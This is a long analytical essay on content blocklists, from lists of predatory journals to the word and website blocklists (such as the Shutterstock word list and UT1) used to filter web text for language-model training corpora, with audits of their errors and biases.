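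Appeals remain the least developed part of these lists. All three blocklists in the table accept them, but Kakamad and colleagues found clear rules for removal in only one of the ten lists they reviewed, which was not one of these three. A publisher can therefore ask Cabells, Kscien or the Norwegian register to reconsider without knowing exactly what it has to show. Shortly before Cabells launched its list, Beall predicted that appeals would be among the hardest things for it to manage.

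### OpenAlex and the case for allowlists

OpenAlex, a free catalogue of research papers and the journals that publish them, decided in 2026 not to build a blocklist. Instead, in September it began showing which of 22 outside lists each journal was on, and by mid-October it covered 61 lists. Users can now filter for papers from journals in the DOAJ, for example, or on a list from the Norwegian register.

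Jason (2026) argues in *Trusted journal lists come to OpenAlex* that blocklists are opaque, go out of date as soon as they appear, attract lawsuits, and do the most damage to journals that are small, new, based in poorer countries or not in English. Jason uses Beall's List as the example and cites OMICS's threat to sue Beall for $1 billion.

OpenAlex does not endorse the journals either. Each list has a page that names its maintainer and the edition in use, and OpenAlex loads a new edition whenever the maintainer publishes one. *The Lancet* is on twelve lists. Some lists include grades, such as the one to three stars that an African and British partnership awards to journals in Africa, Asia and Central America. Users can therefore choose a standard that suits their question, which Beall's single label did not allow.

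Some of these reasons apply to Beall more than to blocklists in general. Cabells has shown that a curator can record why it listed each journal, and an allowlist can go out of date too. The argument about lawsuits is stronger, because an allowlist contains no accusations. But an allowlist can hurt small journals just as badly if nobody has assessed them. OpenAlex addresses this by including lists that Latin American and African organisations made for journals the older indexes had ignored.

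Beall had long argued that allowlists admit bad journals, and that journals can turn bad after they are listed. *Predatory journals and meetings in forensic sciences* notes that he criticised the DOAJ in particular for relying on information from the publishers themselves. Some evidence supported him, including the DOAJ's poor showing in Bohannon's test and the decline of *Experimental & Clinical Cardiology* after its sale. Richtig and colleagues found 224 journals in the DOAJ in 2018 that were also covered by Beall's List, though the overlap could reflect his mistakes as well as the directory's.

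The DOAJ's errors do fairly little harm to an author choosing where to publish. It now lists about 23,000 journals, so an author can avoid everything outside it and still have plenty of choice, though a few of the listed journals will be bad. A person searching for existing research would lose much more by filtering with the DOAJ, because it would remove every subscription journal and any open-access journal that had never applied. If the imaginary *Journal of River Studies* had not applied, its ten-year record of floods would disappear from the results.

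## 2019 to 2022: banned words and a school web filter enter training pipelines

Beall made his list to help researchers decide where to publish, and most people used it for that or something similar. Between 2019 and 2022, language-model developers borrowed blocklists made for purposes quite different from filtering training data. One came from a stock-photo company that wanted to keep rude words out of its search box, and another came from a French university that wanted to control web access on its network.

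The word list led to one of the first audits of what a blocklist removes from training text. Developers have since built much larger corpora with other filters, but later pipelines still use the university's list.

### A word list made for a search box

Colin Raffel and colleagues at Google built the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus, or C4, from Common Crawl's April 2019 snapshot. Google used it to train T5 and the Switch Transformer, two of the largest English language models of their day. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) describes the cleaning rules. Most concerned form, and removed lines with fewer than three words or no closing punctuation, and pages that had fewer than five sentences or were not clearly in English. One rule concerned content, and removed every page that contained any word on a public list of "bad" words.

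Those words come from Shutterstock's *Our List of Dirty, Naughty, Obscene, and Otherwise Bad Words* (2012). The stock photography company used the list to filter suggestions from its search box and recommendation system. It published the list for anyone to reuse and invited additions. The collection now covers 27 languages.

Shutterstock chose the words by asking, "What wouldn't we want to suggest that people look at?" It admitted that the answers were subjective and varied between cultures, so it could only make its best guess. That is a sensible test for a search box, because customers can still type a word that was wrongly left out of the suggestions. But C4 deleted every page that contained a listed word. The list includes "sex", so a hospital's long article on heart disease would be deleted if it mentioned once that symptoms differ by sex.

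Dodge and colleagues published a version of C4 made without the word list, so researchers can compare it with the filtered version to work out what the list removed.

| | Pages | Tokens | Tokens per page |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| C4 without the word list | 395 million | 198 billion | about 500 |
| C4 as released | 365 million | 156 billion | about 430 |
| Removed by the word list | 30 million | 42 billion | about 1,400 |

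The list removed about 8% of the pages but 21% of the text, because the pages it removed were around three times as long as those it kept. Some of that difference is probably due to chance, since a longer page has more words that could match. If one word in 20,000 were on the list, a page of 400 words would have a 2% chance of containing one, and a page of 4,000 words would have an 18% chance. A rule that drops a page for a single word is therefore more likely to remove long documents, which are often the most informative.

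### What the audit found

Dodge and colleagues used a program to sort a random sample of 100,000 excluded pages into 50 clusters by the words they contained. Only 16 of the clusters, containing 31% of the pages, were largely sexual. Others were about science, medicine and health, or about law and politics.

The remaining 69% were not all mistakes. Raffel and colleagues wanted to remove offensive language in general, and a cluster about politics could easily include pages full of slurs. The clusters show what the pages were about, not whether they were offensive. Still, most of what the filter removed was not pornography, though people might have expected it to be.

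Dodge and colleagues then used 22 search patterns for gender, sexual orientation, race and religion to measure how strongly each kind of mention was associated with a page's removal. Words for sexual orientation, such as "lesbian", "gay" and "heterosexual", had the strongest association, ahead of words for race and ethnicity. The researchers also read a random sample of 50 excluded documents that mentioned "lesbian" and "gay". They judged 22% of those mentioning "lesbian" and 36% of those mentioning "gay" to be inoffensive or non-sexual, and several were about subjects such as same-sex marriage.

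The differences between dialects were larger. Dodge and colleagues used a statistical model to assign each page to the variety of English it most resembled.

| Variety of English | Share of pages the word list removed |
|---|---:|
| African American English | 42% |
| Hispanic-aligned English | 32% |
| Other | 7.2% |
| White-aligned English | 6.2% |

One likely reason is that the list includes a slur that many Black speakers have reclaimed and use among themselves. The percentages are less exact than they look, because the model learned its categories from 60 million tweets and US census data, and web pages are not much like tweets. The model also classified the language of a page, which does not establish who wrote it.

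The word list made African American English much scarcer in C4, but it is not the main reason that the corpus contains so little of it. Only 0.07% of the pages in the released corpus fell into that category. If the list removed 42% of such pages, they would have made up only about 0.1% of the corpus without it.

Dodge and colleagues recommended against using blocklists to filter web text at all. They argued that hateful writing often contains no listed word, and that whether a word offends depends on who uses it and where. A longer list would catch more hateful text but also remove more harmless text, and a shorter list would do the reverse.

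The word list was more transparent than Beall's List in one respect. Anyone could read it and, with a copy of a removed page, find the word that had caused the removal. That made the audit possible, although recreating the corpus with Google's scripts would have cost thousands of dollars. By the time the audit appeared, about two years after the crawl, Google had already trained models on the filtered text.

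### A filter for a campus network

The UT1 blocklist consists of websites, so a single word on a page cannot trigger it. It is named after Université Toulouse 1 (now Université Toulouse Capitole), which built it to filter its own internet connection.

OSSIR's *Le filtrage de la navigation Internet* (2005), slides from a French information-security association, describes how the filter worked. The university had about 20,000 users, and unwanted sites were taking up 30% of its bandwidth. The university was also worried about illegal material, viruses and lost working time. Its list had 604,000 entries, and its filter blocked pornography, spyware and pirated software. Staff could switch to a connection without most of these restrictions.

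In one week the filter blocked 8,876 attempts to reach adult sites. The university received about one complaint a week and ten requests to let a site through. The slides present the low number of complaints as a sign of success, which is only partly convincing, since few students would write to the computing service about a blocked pornographic site. But a student who needed a wrongly blocked page knew about the block and could ask someone to lift it. When a corpus developer applies the same list, no one is trying to open the blocked pages, so mistakes go unreported.

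The slides also advise anyone setting up a filter to decide first how many wrongly blocked sites they can accept. They warn that results would "necessarily" differ in a school, a home or a company. A training corpus differs from a university network even more than those settings do.

UT1 soon spread beyond Toulouse. In 2004 the French education ministry required schools to filter their internet access. In a November 2005 reply to a member of parliament, the ministry called the Toulouse list a national reference and recommended it to schools (Assemblée nationale, *Question écrite n° 74873*). By May 2016 the government was describing it as one of the best lists available, used by many organisations outside education (Assemblée nationale, *Question écrite n° 95033*).

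### Categories that are not accusations

Beall's List had one main label, which was an accusation, while UT1 is a collection of about 60 separate lists, many of which imply no wrongdoing. *UT1 Blacklists* (olbat, 2017) provides a public copy with a count for each category. The table gives some of these counts as of October 2024.

| Category | Entries | What it contains |
|---|---:|---|
| adult | 4,642,992 | Sites from erotic to hard pornography |
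| malware | 135,544 | Sites that deliver harmful software |
| shopping | 36,880 | Online shops |
| press | 4,574 | News sites |
| liste_bu | 2,904 | Educational sites, for French libraries |
| blog | 1,485 | Blogs |
| webmail | 413 | Email services |
| child | 75 | Sites suitable for children under ten |
| update | 33 | Software updates |
| sexual_education | 20 | Sex education that filters can mistake for pornography |

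These categories make sense on a campus. The university restricted webmail in its libraries, and the 2005 slides list newspapers among the sites that a filter might block to stop people wasting time. Some categories serve as allowlists. When a computer on the network had a virus, the university blocked its access to everything except the sites needed to repair it, which explains the category called "cleaning" and probably the one for software updates.

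A developer who blocked every domain in the collection would therefore lose news, banking and recipe sites, along with educational sites that the university had chosen for its readers. Anyone using UT1 has to choose among its categories, and that choice can matter more than any individual mistake in them. The adult category contains about 85% of all the entries.

UT1 grew much faster than one person could have checked it. In a note distributed with the files, Prigent, the university employee who maintains the list, counted just over 2 million entries in the adult category in January 2020. By early 2022 the category had about 3.7 million, an average increase of more than 2,000 entries a day, compared with the 50 to 200 a day given for the whole list in the 2005 slides. According to the note, the entries come from a robot, other databases, personal additions and more than a dozen outside contributors.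 At 2,000 a day, the robot and the other databases must have supplied nearly all of them. Almost all the entries in 2020 were for whole domains, and only 68,212 were for individual addresses.

### How accurate was the adult category?

The first useful check of UT1 as a filter for training text came from a French team, mostly at the research institute Inria, that produces the multilingual corpus OSCAR. *Towards a Cleaner Document-Oriented Multilingual Crawled Corpus* (Abadji, Ortiz Suarez and colleagues, 2022) describes OSCAR 22.01, made from a crawl in late 2021. The team used UT1's adult category to label documents and let the corpus's users decide whether to delete them.

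In French, UT1 flagged 32,870 of 52,037,098 documents, or about one in 1,600. C4's word list had removed about one page in 13. The comparison is rough because the corpora are in different languages, but a list of adult websites clearly affects far fewer pages than a list of words that might appear anywhere.

Abadji and colleagues suspected that UT1 might mislabel LGBT sites as pornography, so they searched the flagged documents for pages from tetu.com, the website of the French LGBT magazine têtu. They found 1,063, or 3.2% of the French documents UT1 had flagged. Some of those pages may have been explicit, but all of them were labeled adult because of a single decision about the website.

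They then read the first 100 flagged documents and judged 77 to be correctly labelled, meaning that the page had explicit pornographic content. Two of the 23 errors were from LGBT sites. Most of the errors came from websites that did not belong on the list, and Abadji and colleagues supposed that these addresses had once belonged to adult sites and had since changed hands. If they were right, an entry in UT1 can be correct when it is added and wrong a few years later, as in the frozen copies of Beall's List. Prigent was still updating UT1 several times a week, but adding new sites does not correct old entries.

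If 77% of the 32,870 flagged documents were correctly labelled, about 25,300 would be pornographic and about 7,600 would not. A developer who deleted everything UT1 flagged would then wrongly lose about one in 7,000 of the 52 million French documents, which would matter mainly to the sites concerned.

But the 7,600 is only a rough guess. Even with a random sample of 100, the true share of errors could plausibly be anywhere from 16% to 32%, or 5,200 to 10,600 documents. And the first 100 documents were not a random sample. Neighboring documents in a corpus can come from the same website or the same part of the crawl, and because UT1 lists sites, one wrong entry can produce many errors. If one wrongly listed site supplied 15 of the first 100 documents, it would account for most of the 23 errors, and if têtu had supplied 40, the list would have looked much worse.

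Scaling up the two errors from LGBT sites in the same way gives an estimate of about 660 such documents in the whole French sample, but têtu alone had 1,063 flagged. A better check would draw documents at random from all 32,870, or draw websites at random and count the documents each one supplied.

The check also could not show how much pornography UT1 had missed. An earlier study had found a larger proportion of adult content in a previous version of OSCAR than UT1 flagged in this one, which Abadji and colleagues took as a hint that the list worked badly. A user had the same complaint about a browser add-on based on UT1. The developer, serv-inc, conceded in a reply in *Reviews for adultblacklist* that many of even the ten most popular adult sites were missing from the list, despite its millions of entries.

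In December 2010 a French member of parliament, Jean Glavany, asked the education ministry about a commercial web filter that reportedly stopped teenagers from reaching the family-planning service, gay associations and a condom manufacturer. He complained in the Assemblée nationale's *Question écrite n° 96992* that the filter's criteria were unknown and its list was secret. UT1 is more transparent, since anyone can download it and look up a site, which is how Abadji and colleagues could test it. But owners who find their site in the adult category still won't learn whether a person or a robot put it there, or why.

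### One maintainer, with a university behind the list

Anyone who finds a mistake in UT1 can report it. In 2005 the ministry offered schools a web address for proposing additions and removals, and in 2011 it described an online form covering the four main lists. The university has its own form, and serv-inc used it to add missing sites. In his note, Prigent also concedes that "mistakes may exist" and asks people to report them by email. The note doesn't describe any further procedure, including how a site can show that it belongs elsewhere.

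All of these accounts point to Fabrice Prigent. Abadji and colleagues write that Prigent updates the list two or three times a week. Prigent is also listed as the manager in Olbat's copy, where users are told to send changes to the maintainer, and in another copy described by cbuijs (2018) in *ut1*. In *shalla list off*, a forum thread about blocklists, jonathanlee described emailing Prigent some addresses to add and getting an automatic reply that Prigent would be back in early January. The reply suggests that nobody else was handling the inbox.

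UT1 nevertheless has more institutional backing than Beall's List had. Beall's university had no part in his list, whereas Université Toulouse Capitole publishes UT1 on its website and uses it on its network, and the list is named after the university. The university's July 2026 organisation chart lists Prigent as in charge of information-systems security (UT Capitole, 2026), so maintaining a web filter is at least close to Prigent's official job. A site owner who complained to the university would be complaining about one of its own services, which a French ministry had recommended to every school in the country.

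If Prigent retired, the university could ask a colleague to take over, and would have a practical reason to as long as it still filtered its own network. It might instead decide that a commercial product was less trouble. Copies such as olbat's would survive, but olbat only mirrors the university's files and does not correct them. The university therefore protects UT1 better against the kind of pressure that ended Beall's List than against the loss of its maintainer.

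### What happened when Shalla's list closed

Shalla's list, another free collection of websites sorted by category, has already closed. Many people used it in firewalls alongside UT1 or instead of it. Its website belonged to Christiane Kronberg, the owner of a German security consultancy, according to Kornexl (2022), *SquidGuard.org is not responding*. The list closed for "personal reasons and the political situation in this country", according to the closing notice quoted in a forum thread started by emanuelgaio (2022), *shalla list off*. The notice did not explain the political situation. A forum member asked his German relatives whether anything had changed, and they told him it hadn't.

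The date of the closure is uncertain. *Shalla block list is offline but still available in pfBlocker* (Chris W, 2023) puts it in January 2022, while a developer of the IPFire firewall remembered it as 2020 or earlier. The Internet Archive saved a copy of the list from Shalla's website in May 2021, so the later date is closer. The uncertainty may not matter much, because Kornexl wrote that nobody had maintained the list for many years before it disappeared, so its users were already relying on old information.

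When emanuelgaio asked for a replacement for Shalla's list, another user answered that the list seemed to be working and had just downloaded without errors. PfBlockerNG, an add-on for the pfSense firewall, kept Shalla's list as an option. In March 2023 Chris W reported that the download failed, and users later complained that versions from 2024 still included the dead option. pfSense's manual was corrected sooner. *Correction #13107* records the removal of its links to Shalla's list and to another list that also seemed to be dead.

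Some users kept their old copies. One had switched off updates for both Shalla's list and UT1, reasoning that the outdated data still produced several hundred hits in the chosen categories. Others downloaded the archived copy. Many moved to UT1, but one user who tried it on three firewalls found that two could not handle it.

A firewall produces an error message when it can no longer download a blocklist, but a training pipeline that reads a saved copy from disk does not. If UT1 were discontinued, developers could keep filtering new crawls with the last version they had downloaded. That version would miss every adult site created since then and still block addresses that had passed to new owners.

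Shalla's closure also left more people dependent on Toulouse. Around the end of 2025, a developer at IPFire wrote that the firewall's users had only one list left, UT1, which was great but did not always suit them. The project therefore built its own. heise online's *IPFire introduces free domain blocklist DBL* reports that the new list covers malware, phishing, advertising, pornography, gambling and a few other categories, and can send users updates instantly.

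## 2023 to 2026: how large pipelines apply and correct website blocklists

After Shalla's list closed, many firewall users had only UT1 to fall back on. Several developers of large training corpora also rely on UT1, but they can run it over hundreds of millions of pages, see what it removes and correct it before training. The Abu Dhabi team that built the Falcon language models did this in 2023 for its RefinedWeb corpus, and later projects often reused the team's filter.

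### From an address to a decision

Suppose a filter receives the page at www.gardenforum.example/trees/pruning. It first splits the address into the host name, www.gardenforum.example, and the path, trees/pruning.

Next, the program reduces the host name to the part that somebody registered, gardenforum.example, which security researchers call the root domain. This is usually the last two pieces of the name. But a company can register orchard.co.uk and not co.uk, so a program that always kept two pieces would treat all .co.uk addresses as one website.

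The program then looks the name up in the blocklist. In the *Olmo 3* pipeline, URL filtering took only 1.68% of the processing time.

If a site's name is not on the blocklist, many filters then check the page's address for suspicious words. Penedo and colleagues built three word lists for RefinedWeb. The filter rejects a page if a word on the strict list, such as "groupsex", appears anywhere in the address, even inside a longer word or broken up by dots or hyphens. Words on the hard list, such as "porn", "xxx" or "orgy", count only as whole words. For words on the soft list, such as "sex", "webcam" and "escort", the filter rejects a page only if the address contains at least two of them.

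The table applies these rules to some invented addresses.

| Address | What the rules find | Result |
|---|---|---|
| clinic.example/sex-differences-in-heart-disease | One soft word | Kept |
| charity.example/webcam-sex-blackmail-advice | Two soft words | Removed |
| lawreview.example/revenge-porn-statutes | A hard word | Removed |
| sport.example/games-of-the-xxx-olympiad | A hard word | Removed |
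| bilar.example/sex-ford-escort-till-salu | Two soft words | Removed |
| opera.example/porgy-and-bess | "orgy", but not as a whole word | Kept |

The soft list is meant to protect medical and legal pages. It protects the page about heart disease but not the charity's advice on blackmail. The Swedish page advertises six Ford Escorts, and "sex" is Swedish for "six". A word list tuned on English pages can easily fail in another language.

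Small changes to the matching rules can also change which pages are rejected. Gowtham and colleagues use RefinedWeb's names strict, hard and soft in their FLUX pipeline, but their strict rule matches only whole words and their hard rule matches a listed word's letters anywhere in the address. If they also borrowed RefinedWeb's word lists, FLUX would reject the page about *Porgy and Bess*.

### Domain, subdomain or path

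A blocklist entry can cover all or part of a website. In a URL filter documented by the Apache Software Foundation, a rule for a host applies to that exact name, a rule for a domain also applies to every name that ends in it, and either can be limited to certain paths.

The choice matters little for a site with one owner but a great deal for a blogging platform. Suppose blogs.example hosts 100,000 blogs of 50 pages each, and every blog has its own subdomain, such as anna.blogs.example. A thousand of the blogs are pornographic, each with 40 explicit pages and 10 harmless ones.

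| What the curator lists | Entries needed | Pages removed | Harmless pages removed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| The whole platform | 1 | 5,000,000 | 4,960,000 |
| Each pornographic blog | 1,000 | 50,000 | 10,000 |
| Each explicit page | 40,000 | 40,000 | 0 |

Listing the whole platform is tempting for a curator whose main aim is to keep pornography off a campus network, because one entry blocks every pornographic page on it. But in a training corpus, the same entry removes almost five million harmless pages.

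A carefully curated blocklist can still fail because of how a program applies it. FLUX reduces each address to its registered domain and looks for an exact match on the list. If it reduces every blog on a hosting platform to blogs.example, entries for individual blogs never match, and the filter can only block or keep the whole platform. Some programs avoid this by treating the platform's domain as a suffix like co.uk, so that each blog counts as a separate domain.

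*Octen-WebGR* (2026), the report on a search model that recalls web addresses from memory, describes a more flexible method that checked the full host name and every parent domain against UT1. An entry for one blog then removes only that blog, although an entry for the platform still removes every blog on it. No domain list can single out one person's pages on a site like university.example/~anna, where each person has their own path but everyone shares a host name.

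Security companies have the same trouble with shared platforms. Liu, Sun and colleagues studied false alarms reported by a large security vendor's customers in *Indicator of Benignity*. Sites on weebly.com, a website-building service, accounted for 2,125 of the reports. The root domain with the next most reports, blogspot.com, had 146. Six of the ten most-reported domains belonged to hosting or software services that let outsiders set up their own subdomains.

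### What RefinedWeb's developers checked

Penedo and colleagues used ten of UT1's categories. The adult category supplied 4,516,478 entries, about 99% of the total. The phishing and malware category supplied most of the rest, with 42,445. The smaller categories included dating, gambling, chat, and one for hate and racism, which had only 390 entries. Penedo and colleagues also blocked file-hosting sites, because they expected to find little usable text there, but did not use the categories for news sites and online shops.

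The team noticed that the list was blocking sites it shouldn't, so they ran it over 832 million pages. It matched 6.04 million of them, or 0.73%, with matches per entry ranging from one to about 79,000. The team inspected every entry with more than 4,000 matches and took the harmless ones off the list. These numbered fewer than 100 but accounted for a significant share of the blocked pages.

This was a good use of a few people's time. The list matched 6.04 million pages, so at most 1,510 entries can have had more than 4,000 matches each, and the team had to check no more than one entry in 3,000. Penedo and colleagues do not say how much text the corrections saved. In an invented example, correcting 80 harmless domains with an average of 15,000 matches each would have saved 1.2 million pages, about a fifth of everything the list had matched.

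Correcting a blocklist by removing a blogging platform also readmits the platform's pornographic blogs, except those that the word rules or later filters catch. *falcon urls*, a published list of addresses from RefinedWeb, includes a page from onlyoddduck.wordpress.com, so the filter cannot have blocked all of WordPress's platform. A developer who can't separate the blogs has to block or keep all of them, and keeping them is probably right for most platforms.

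### What the check could miss

The inspection could detect only mistakes that affected more than 4,000 pages in the sample. Suppose the list also contained 2,000 wrongly listed small sites, or 0.04% of its entries, with 300 matched pages each. Each site would fall far below the threshold, but together they would lose 600,000 pages. After the team had saved the 1.2 million pages on large sites, about one in eight of the remaining 4.84 million matches would still be wrong.

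The têtu case suggests that such sites exist. The French LGBT magazine supplied 1,063 of the documents that UT1 flagged in the OSCAR corpus. A site with that many matches in RefinedWeb's sample would have been far below the threshold, so nobody would have looked at it.

A site below the threshold was not necessarily small, either. The Falcon team tested 832 million pages, and *Olmo 3* started from about 300 times as many documents. If the tested pages had been a random sample from a pool that large, a site just under the threshold could have lost 1.2 million documents, counting repeated captures of the same page.

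The team could also have checked a random sample with little extra work. In the invented example, someone who read 300 pages drawn at random from the remaining matches would expect to find about 37 harmless ones. This would show the team that it had a problem worth pursuing, though it would not identify the other wrongly listed sites.

### Mistakes that only one person reports

The best evidence that wrongly listed sites are mostly small comes from a related kind of list, one of malicious domains. The vendor that Liu and colleagues studied runs dozens of detection programs, which flag about 1.6 million new domains a day. More than 65,000 organisations use the results in their firewalls. When a firewall blocks a site that a customer needs, the customer can ask the vendor to reconsider, and one of its researchers investigates.

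Between 2019 and 2024 the vendor received 123,491 such reports and accepted 98% of them. Of the names customers reported, 97.7% came up only once. Most of these names also belonged to different root domains, so the researchers could not save much work by reviewing related sites together.

The vendor already protected popular sites with an allowlist. Liu and colleagues tested whether more such lists would help, and found that four popularity rankings combined covered only about 38% of the root domains in the reports. Only about half of the root domains were in the top five million of a separate ranking based on data from Chrome users, and an allowlist that long could let through far too many malicious sites. Protecting well-known sites, or inspecting the most frequently matched ones as the Falcon team did, therefore leaves most of the individual mistakes uncorrected.

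These figures do not measure UT1's accuracy. They cover suspected malware and phishing, and they count names, while a corpus developer also cares how many pages each site has. Many of the accepted reports were about hacked sites that their owners had since cleaned, so the vendor had been right to flag them at first.

A blocklist entry that is correct today can still remove text that is mostly harmless, because a URL filter checks a page's address but not when the page was crawled. *Olmo 3* draws on crawls from 2013 to 2024. If hackers took over bakery.example in 2022 and a curator listed it, the filter would also remove the bread recipes crawled in 2014. The same could happen if the bakery had closed and the operator of a pornographic site had bought its address.

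Even people who use a blocklist every day are slow to notice its errors. Only about 10% of error reports reached the vendor within a week of the site being flagged, and half took more than 120 days. Anyone who filters a corpus with the latest copy of a blocklist will therefore use many entries that nobody has yet had time to dispute.

Liu and colleagues also built a program to find wrongly flagged sites before anyone complains. It searches the web for evidence that a site is legitimate and follows the chain of recommendations back to a government body. They ran it on 15 million names that the vendor had flagged over two months. It found evidence for 6,571, and the vendor agreed that 4,338 of those were false alarms. Another 2,051 were legitimate sites that had been hacked, and the evidence was wrong for the other 182.

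A corpus developer could use the same method on a website blocklist. It would work best for sites that official bodies mention, such as those of clinics or local businesses. A personal blog or a forum for gay teenagers might have no official body to vouch for it, so automatic correction could fix some kinds of wrong listing more often than others.

### What FLUX removed

Gowtham and colleagues give two descriptions of how FLUX uses UT1. In the main text, they refer to domains associated with adult content, but in the technical appendix they write that FLUX rejects domains in any UT1 category. They don't list the categories they loaded. If they loaded the whole collection, FLUX would also reject news sites and shops.

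The removal figures make this unlikely, although they are also inconsistent. The UT1 stage removed 12,057 documents containing 16.75 million tokens, which Gowtham and colleagues report as 0.26% of the text. But they put the total input at 424.9 billion tokens, and 16.75 million is 0.004% of that. The 0.26% figure would fit a total of about 6.4 billion tokens. All the URL stages show the same discrepancy, so the team may have measured them on a small part of the data.

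On either figure, FLUX removed a smaller share than RefinedWeb's ten categories, which matched 0.73% of pages. Adding thousands of news sites and tens of thousands of shops should have raised the share, so Gowtham and colleagues probably loaded only the adult category or a few similar ones. Their exact matching could also have lowered the figure, because it may have missed entries for subdomains. Reporting the categories and the download date would have settled the question.

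The three word rules together removed 3,284 documents, about a quarter as many as UT1. The hard rule, which matches letters anywhere in an address, removed 2,545 of these. Some of those 2,545 may have been pages like the one about *Porgy and Bess*, but the totals do not show how many.

### Which corpora share the list

RefinedWeb's filter spread mainly through FineWeb, a corpus of 15 trillion tokens. *The FineWeb Datasets* (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2024) uses a setup from RefinedWeb that includes a blocklist for adult content. Guilherme Penedo is the first author of both papers.

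Other developers then built on FineWeb. *GneissWeb* (2025) starts from FineWeb's text, so it lacks any site that the blocklist had already removed. *FineWeb2* covers the languages that FineWeb had set aside. Its developers applied the blocklist to the whole crawl before separating out English, so the same list of websites affects every language in the multilingual corpus, which was built from the remaining 60% of documents. The developers of *Olmo 3* borrowed lists of words and word fragments banned from web addresses from both FineWeb and RefinedWeb, and used them to remove 2.3 billion documents.

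RedPajama-V2's developers released 84 crawls unfiltered, with labels that others could use for filtering. *The Lucie-7B LLM and the Lucie Training Dataset* (2025), on an open multilingual model, describes RedPajama's labels from UT1 as "indicating toxicity". Lucie's developers deleted every page with such a label. Many UT1 categories have nothing to do with toxicity, so users need to know which categories a label covers.

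Lucie's developers also used FineWeb-Edu, a selection of educational pages from FineWeb, so both of their sources of web text were filtered with the same kind of blocklist.

The table compares the filters. A dash marks a detail that the developers' descriptions of the filter leave out.

| Corpus or project | Source of the URL filter | Categories | Corrections | Share removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
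| RefinedWeb (2023) | UT1 and its own word lists | Ten, mostly adult | Fewer than 100 domains | 0.73% of pages, before corrections |
| RedPajama-V2 | UT1, as labels | — | — | None |
| FineWeb (2024) | RefinedWeb's set-up | Adult content | — | — |
| GneissWeb (2025) | Inherited from FineWeb | Adult content | — | — |
| FineWeb2 (2025) | FineWeb's filter | Adult content | — | — |
| Lucie (2025) | RedPajama's labels and FineWeb-Edu | — | — | — |
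| Olmo 3 (2025) | Word lists from FineWeb and RefinedWeb | Banned words | — | 0.9% of documents |
| FLUX (2026) | UT1 and three word lists | Probably adult only | — | 0.26% of text, as printed |
| Octen-WebGR (2026) | UT1 and a list of malware addresses | Adult, malware, phishing, crypto-jacking, stalkerware | — | 2.6% of addresses, with other screening |

The percentages are not directly comparable because they count different things in different crawls. Octen-WebGR's percentage includes the removal of URLs that contained an email address or a password.

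The number of corpora that depend on UT1 is easy to underestimate. Stranisci and Hardmeier surveyed 55 reports on language models and listed only Falcon as using a URL blocklist. But a developer who trains on FineWeb also uses one, perhaps without mentioning it or knowing.

Many corpora therefore seem to share one curator's mistakes, at least in part. The overlap matters because developers often combine corpora. If two corpora each lost 1% of good sites independently, only about 0.01% would be missing after combining them, but if both lost the same 1% through a shared list, the full 1% would still be missing.

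It is less clear how much the mistakes overlap, because the projects used different copies of UT1, loaded different categories and matched addresses differently. Still, the adult category was less than 3% larger in October 2024 than in the version used for RefinedWeb, so most old mistakes probably remained in later copies. Someone could check by searching each corpus's published addresses for a few wrongly listed sites. Any page found would show that its site had got through, but a missing site would be weaker evidence of blocking, because another filter might have removed it.

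A different curator would probably have made different mistakes. In *Is Protective DNS Blocking the Wild West?*, Plonka, Palacio and Perouli (2025) compared UT1's malware list with two other free lists of dangerous domains, using a week of traffic from a network for universities, schools and similar institutions. Of the names people looked up, UT1 flagged 236 and one of the other lists flagged 2,907, but only 27 were on both. One curator blocked a popular domain that another had deliberately left unblocked.

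Some of this disagreement is legitimate, because the curators were looking for different threats. Plonka and colleagues could not easily tell which disagreements had this cause, since the lists mostly lacked reasons for individual entries. Their study covers malware, so it does not show whether curators disagree as much about pornography, which a person can usually recognize by looking at the site.

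Blocking a site also does not necessarily remove all its text. *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?* (2025) examined the effect of filtering FineWeb-Edu to remove websites that had opted out of crawling. The filtered corpus still contained passages from *The New York Times* because other sites had quoted them. A famous newspaper's text is likely to survive in this way, but blocking gardenforum.example removes the forum's pruning advice completely if nobody has copied it.

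The order of blocklist filtering and deduplication can affect whether copied text stays in the dataset. Suppose that gardenforum.example is on the blocklist and another site has copied its advice. If the blocklist runs first, only the copy reaches deduplication, which keeps it. If deduplication runs first, it may discard the copy and keep the original, which the blocklist then removes too.

### Testing the filter by training models

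No published experiment seems to have trained otherwise identical models with and without a URL blocklist. The closest attempts combine it with other filters.

Penedo and colleagues trained more than 70 models to choose FineWeb's filters. The relevant test used models of 1.71 billion parameters, each trained on about 28 billion tokens. The models scored better when the team first filtered the training data with the adult blocklist, a language filter, and rules against repetition and low quality. But the team applied all of these together, so the improvement doesn't show that the blocklist helped.

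When the team examined the filters from C4, it did not test three of the rules individually because each removed less than 0.5% of the tokens. A URL blocklist removes a similarly small share.

Gowtham and colleagues trained models on data from four versions of their pipeline, but all four used the URL filter, so the comparison cannot show its effect. The results are more useful for judging C4's list of banned words. Two versions applied the list to whole documents. The final version dropped it and added six rules for cutting individual lines. After these changes, the text left after deduplication rose from 21.0 billion tokens to 27.2 billion, and the average test score rose from 44.68 to 45.45. The word list evidently was not needed for a good score, though the new line rules may have caused the improvement. The team also ran each test only once.

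Stranisci and Hardmeier compared seven filtering methods by how many mentions of different groups of people each removed. They tested word lists, toxicity classifiers and quality filters, but no URL list.

*Octen-WebGR* reports a before-and-after figure for search rather than training. It removed 5.3 million addresses from the table of results that its larger model could return, mostly because of UT1's adult list. It calculates that this would lower the share of searches with the right page in first place from 59.6% to 58.7%. Part of that drop must be intended, since some people were presumably looking for adult sites.

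An ordinary training experiment might not detect the mistakes anyway. In the invented example of 2,000 small sites, the wrongly removed pages made up less than a tenth of 1% of the sample, too little to change a model's average score much. A better experiment would restore the wrongly blocked pages and test the models on the subjects those pages covered, such as contraception or LGBT history.

### Asking a language model to judge the site

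Some developers have begun to replace borrowed blocklists with judgments by a language model. *Data Scout* (2026) describes a crawler that collects text on chosen subjects. Before the crawler visits a site, a language model labels the domain as acceptable, copyright-heavy, adult, spam or social media, and gives a one-sentence reason.

Giving a reason for each entry seems an improvement on Beall and UT1's maintainer, who mostly did not publish them, but the model receives only the domain names, not the pages. It can draw on its training for a well-known site, but for gardenforum.example it would have to guess from the name, and could write a convincing reason with no evidence behind it. The instructions also require it to choose the closest label if none fits.

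When the developers gave the model 50 to 100 domains at a time, its answers no longer followed the required format consistently, so they reduced the number to five. They also save each verdict and reuse it in later experiments. This keeps costs down, but a wrong verdict remains in use until somebody clears it.

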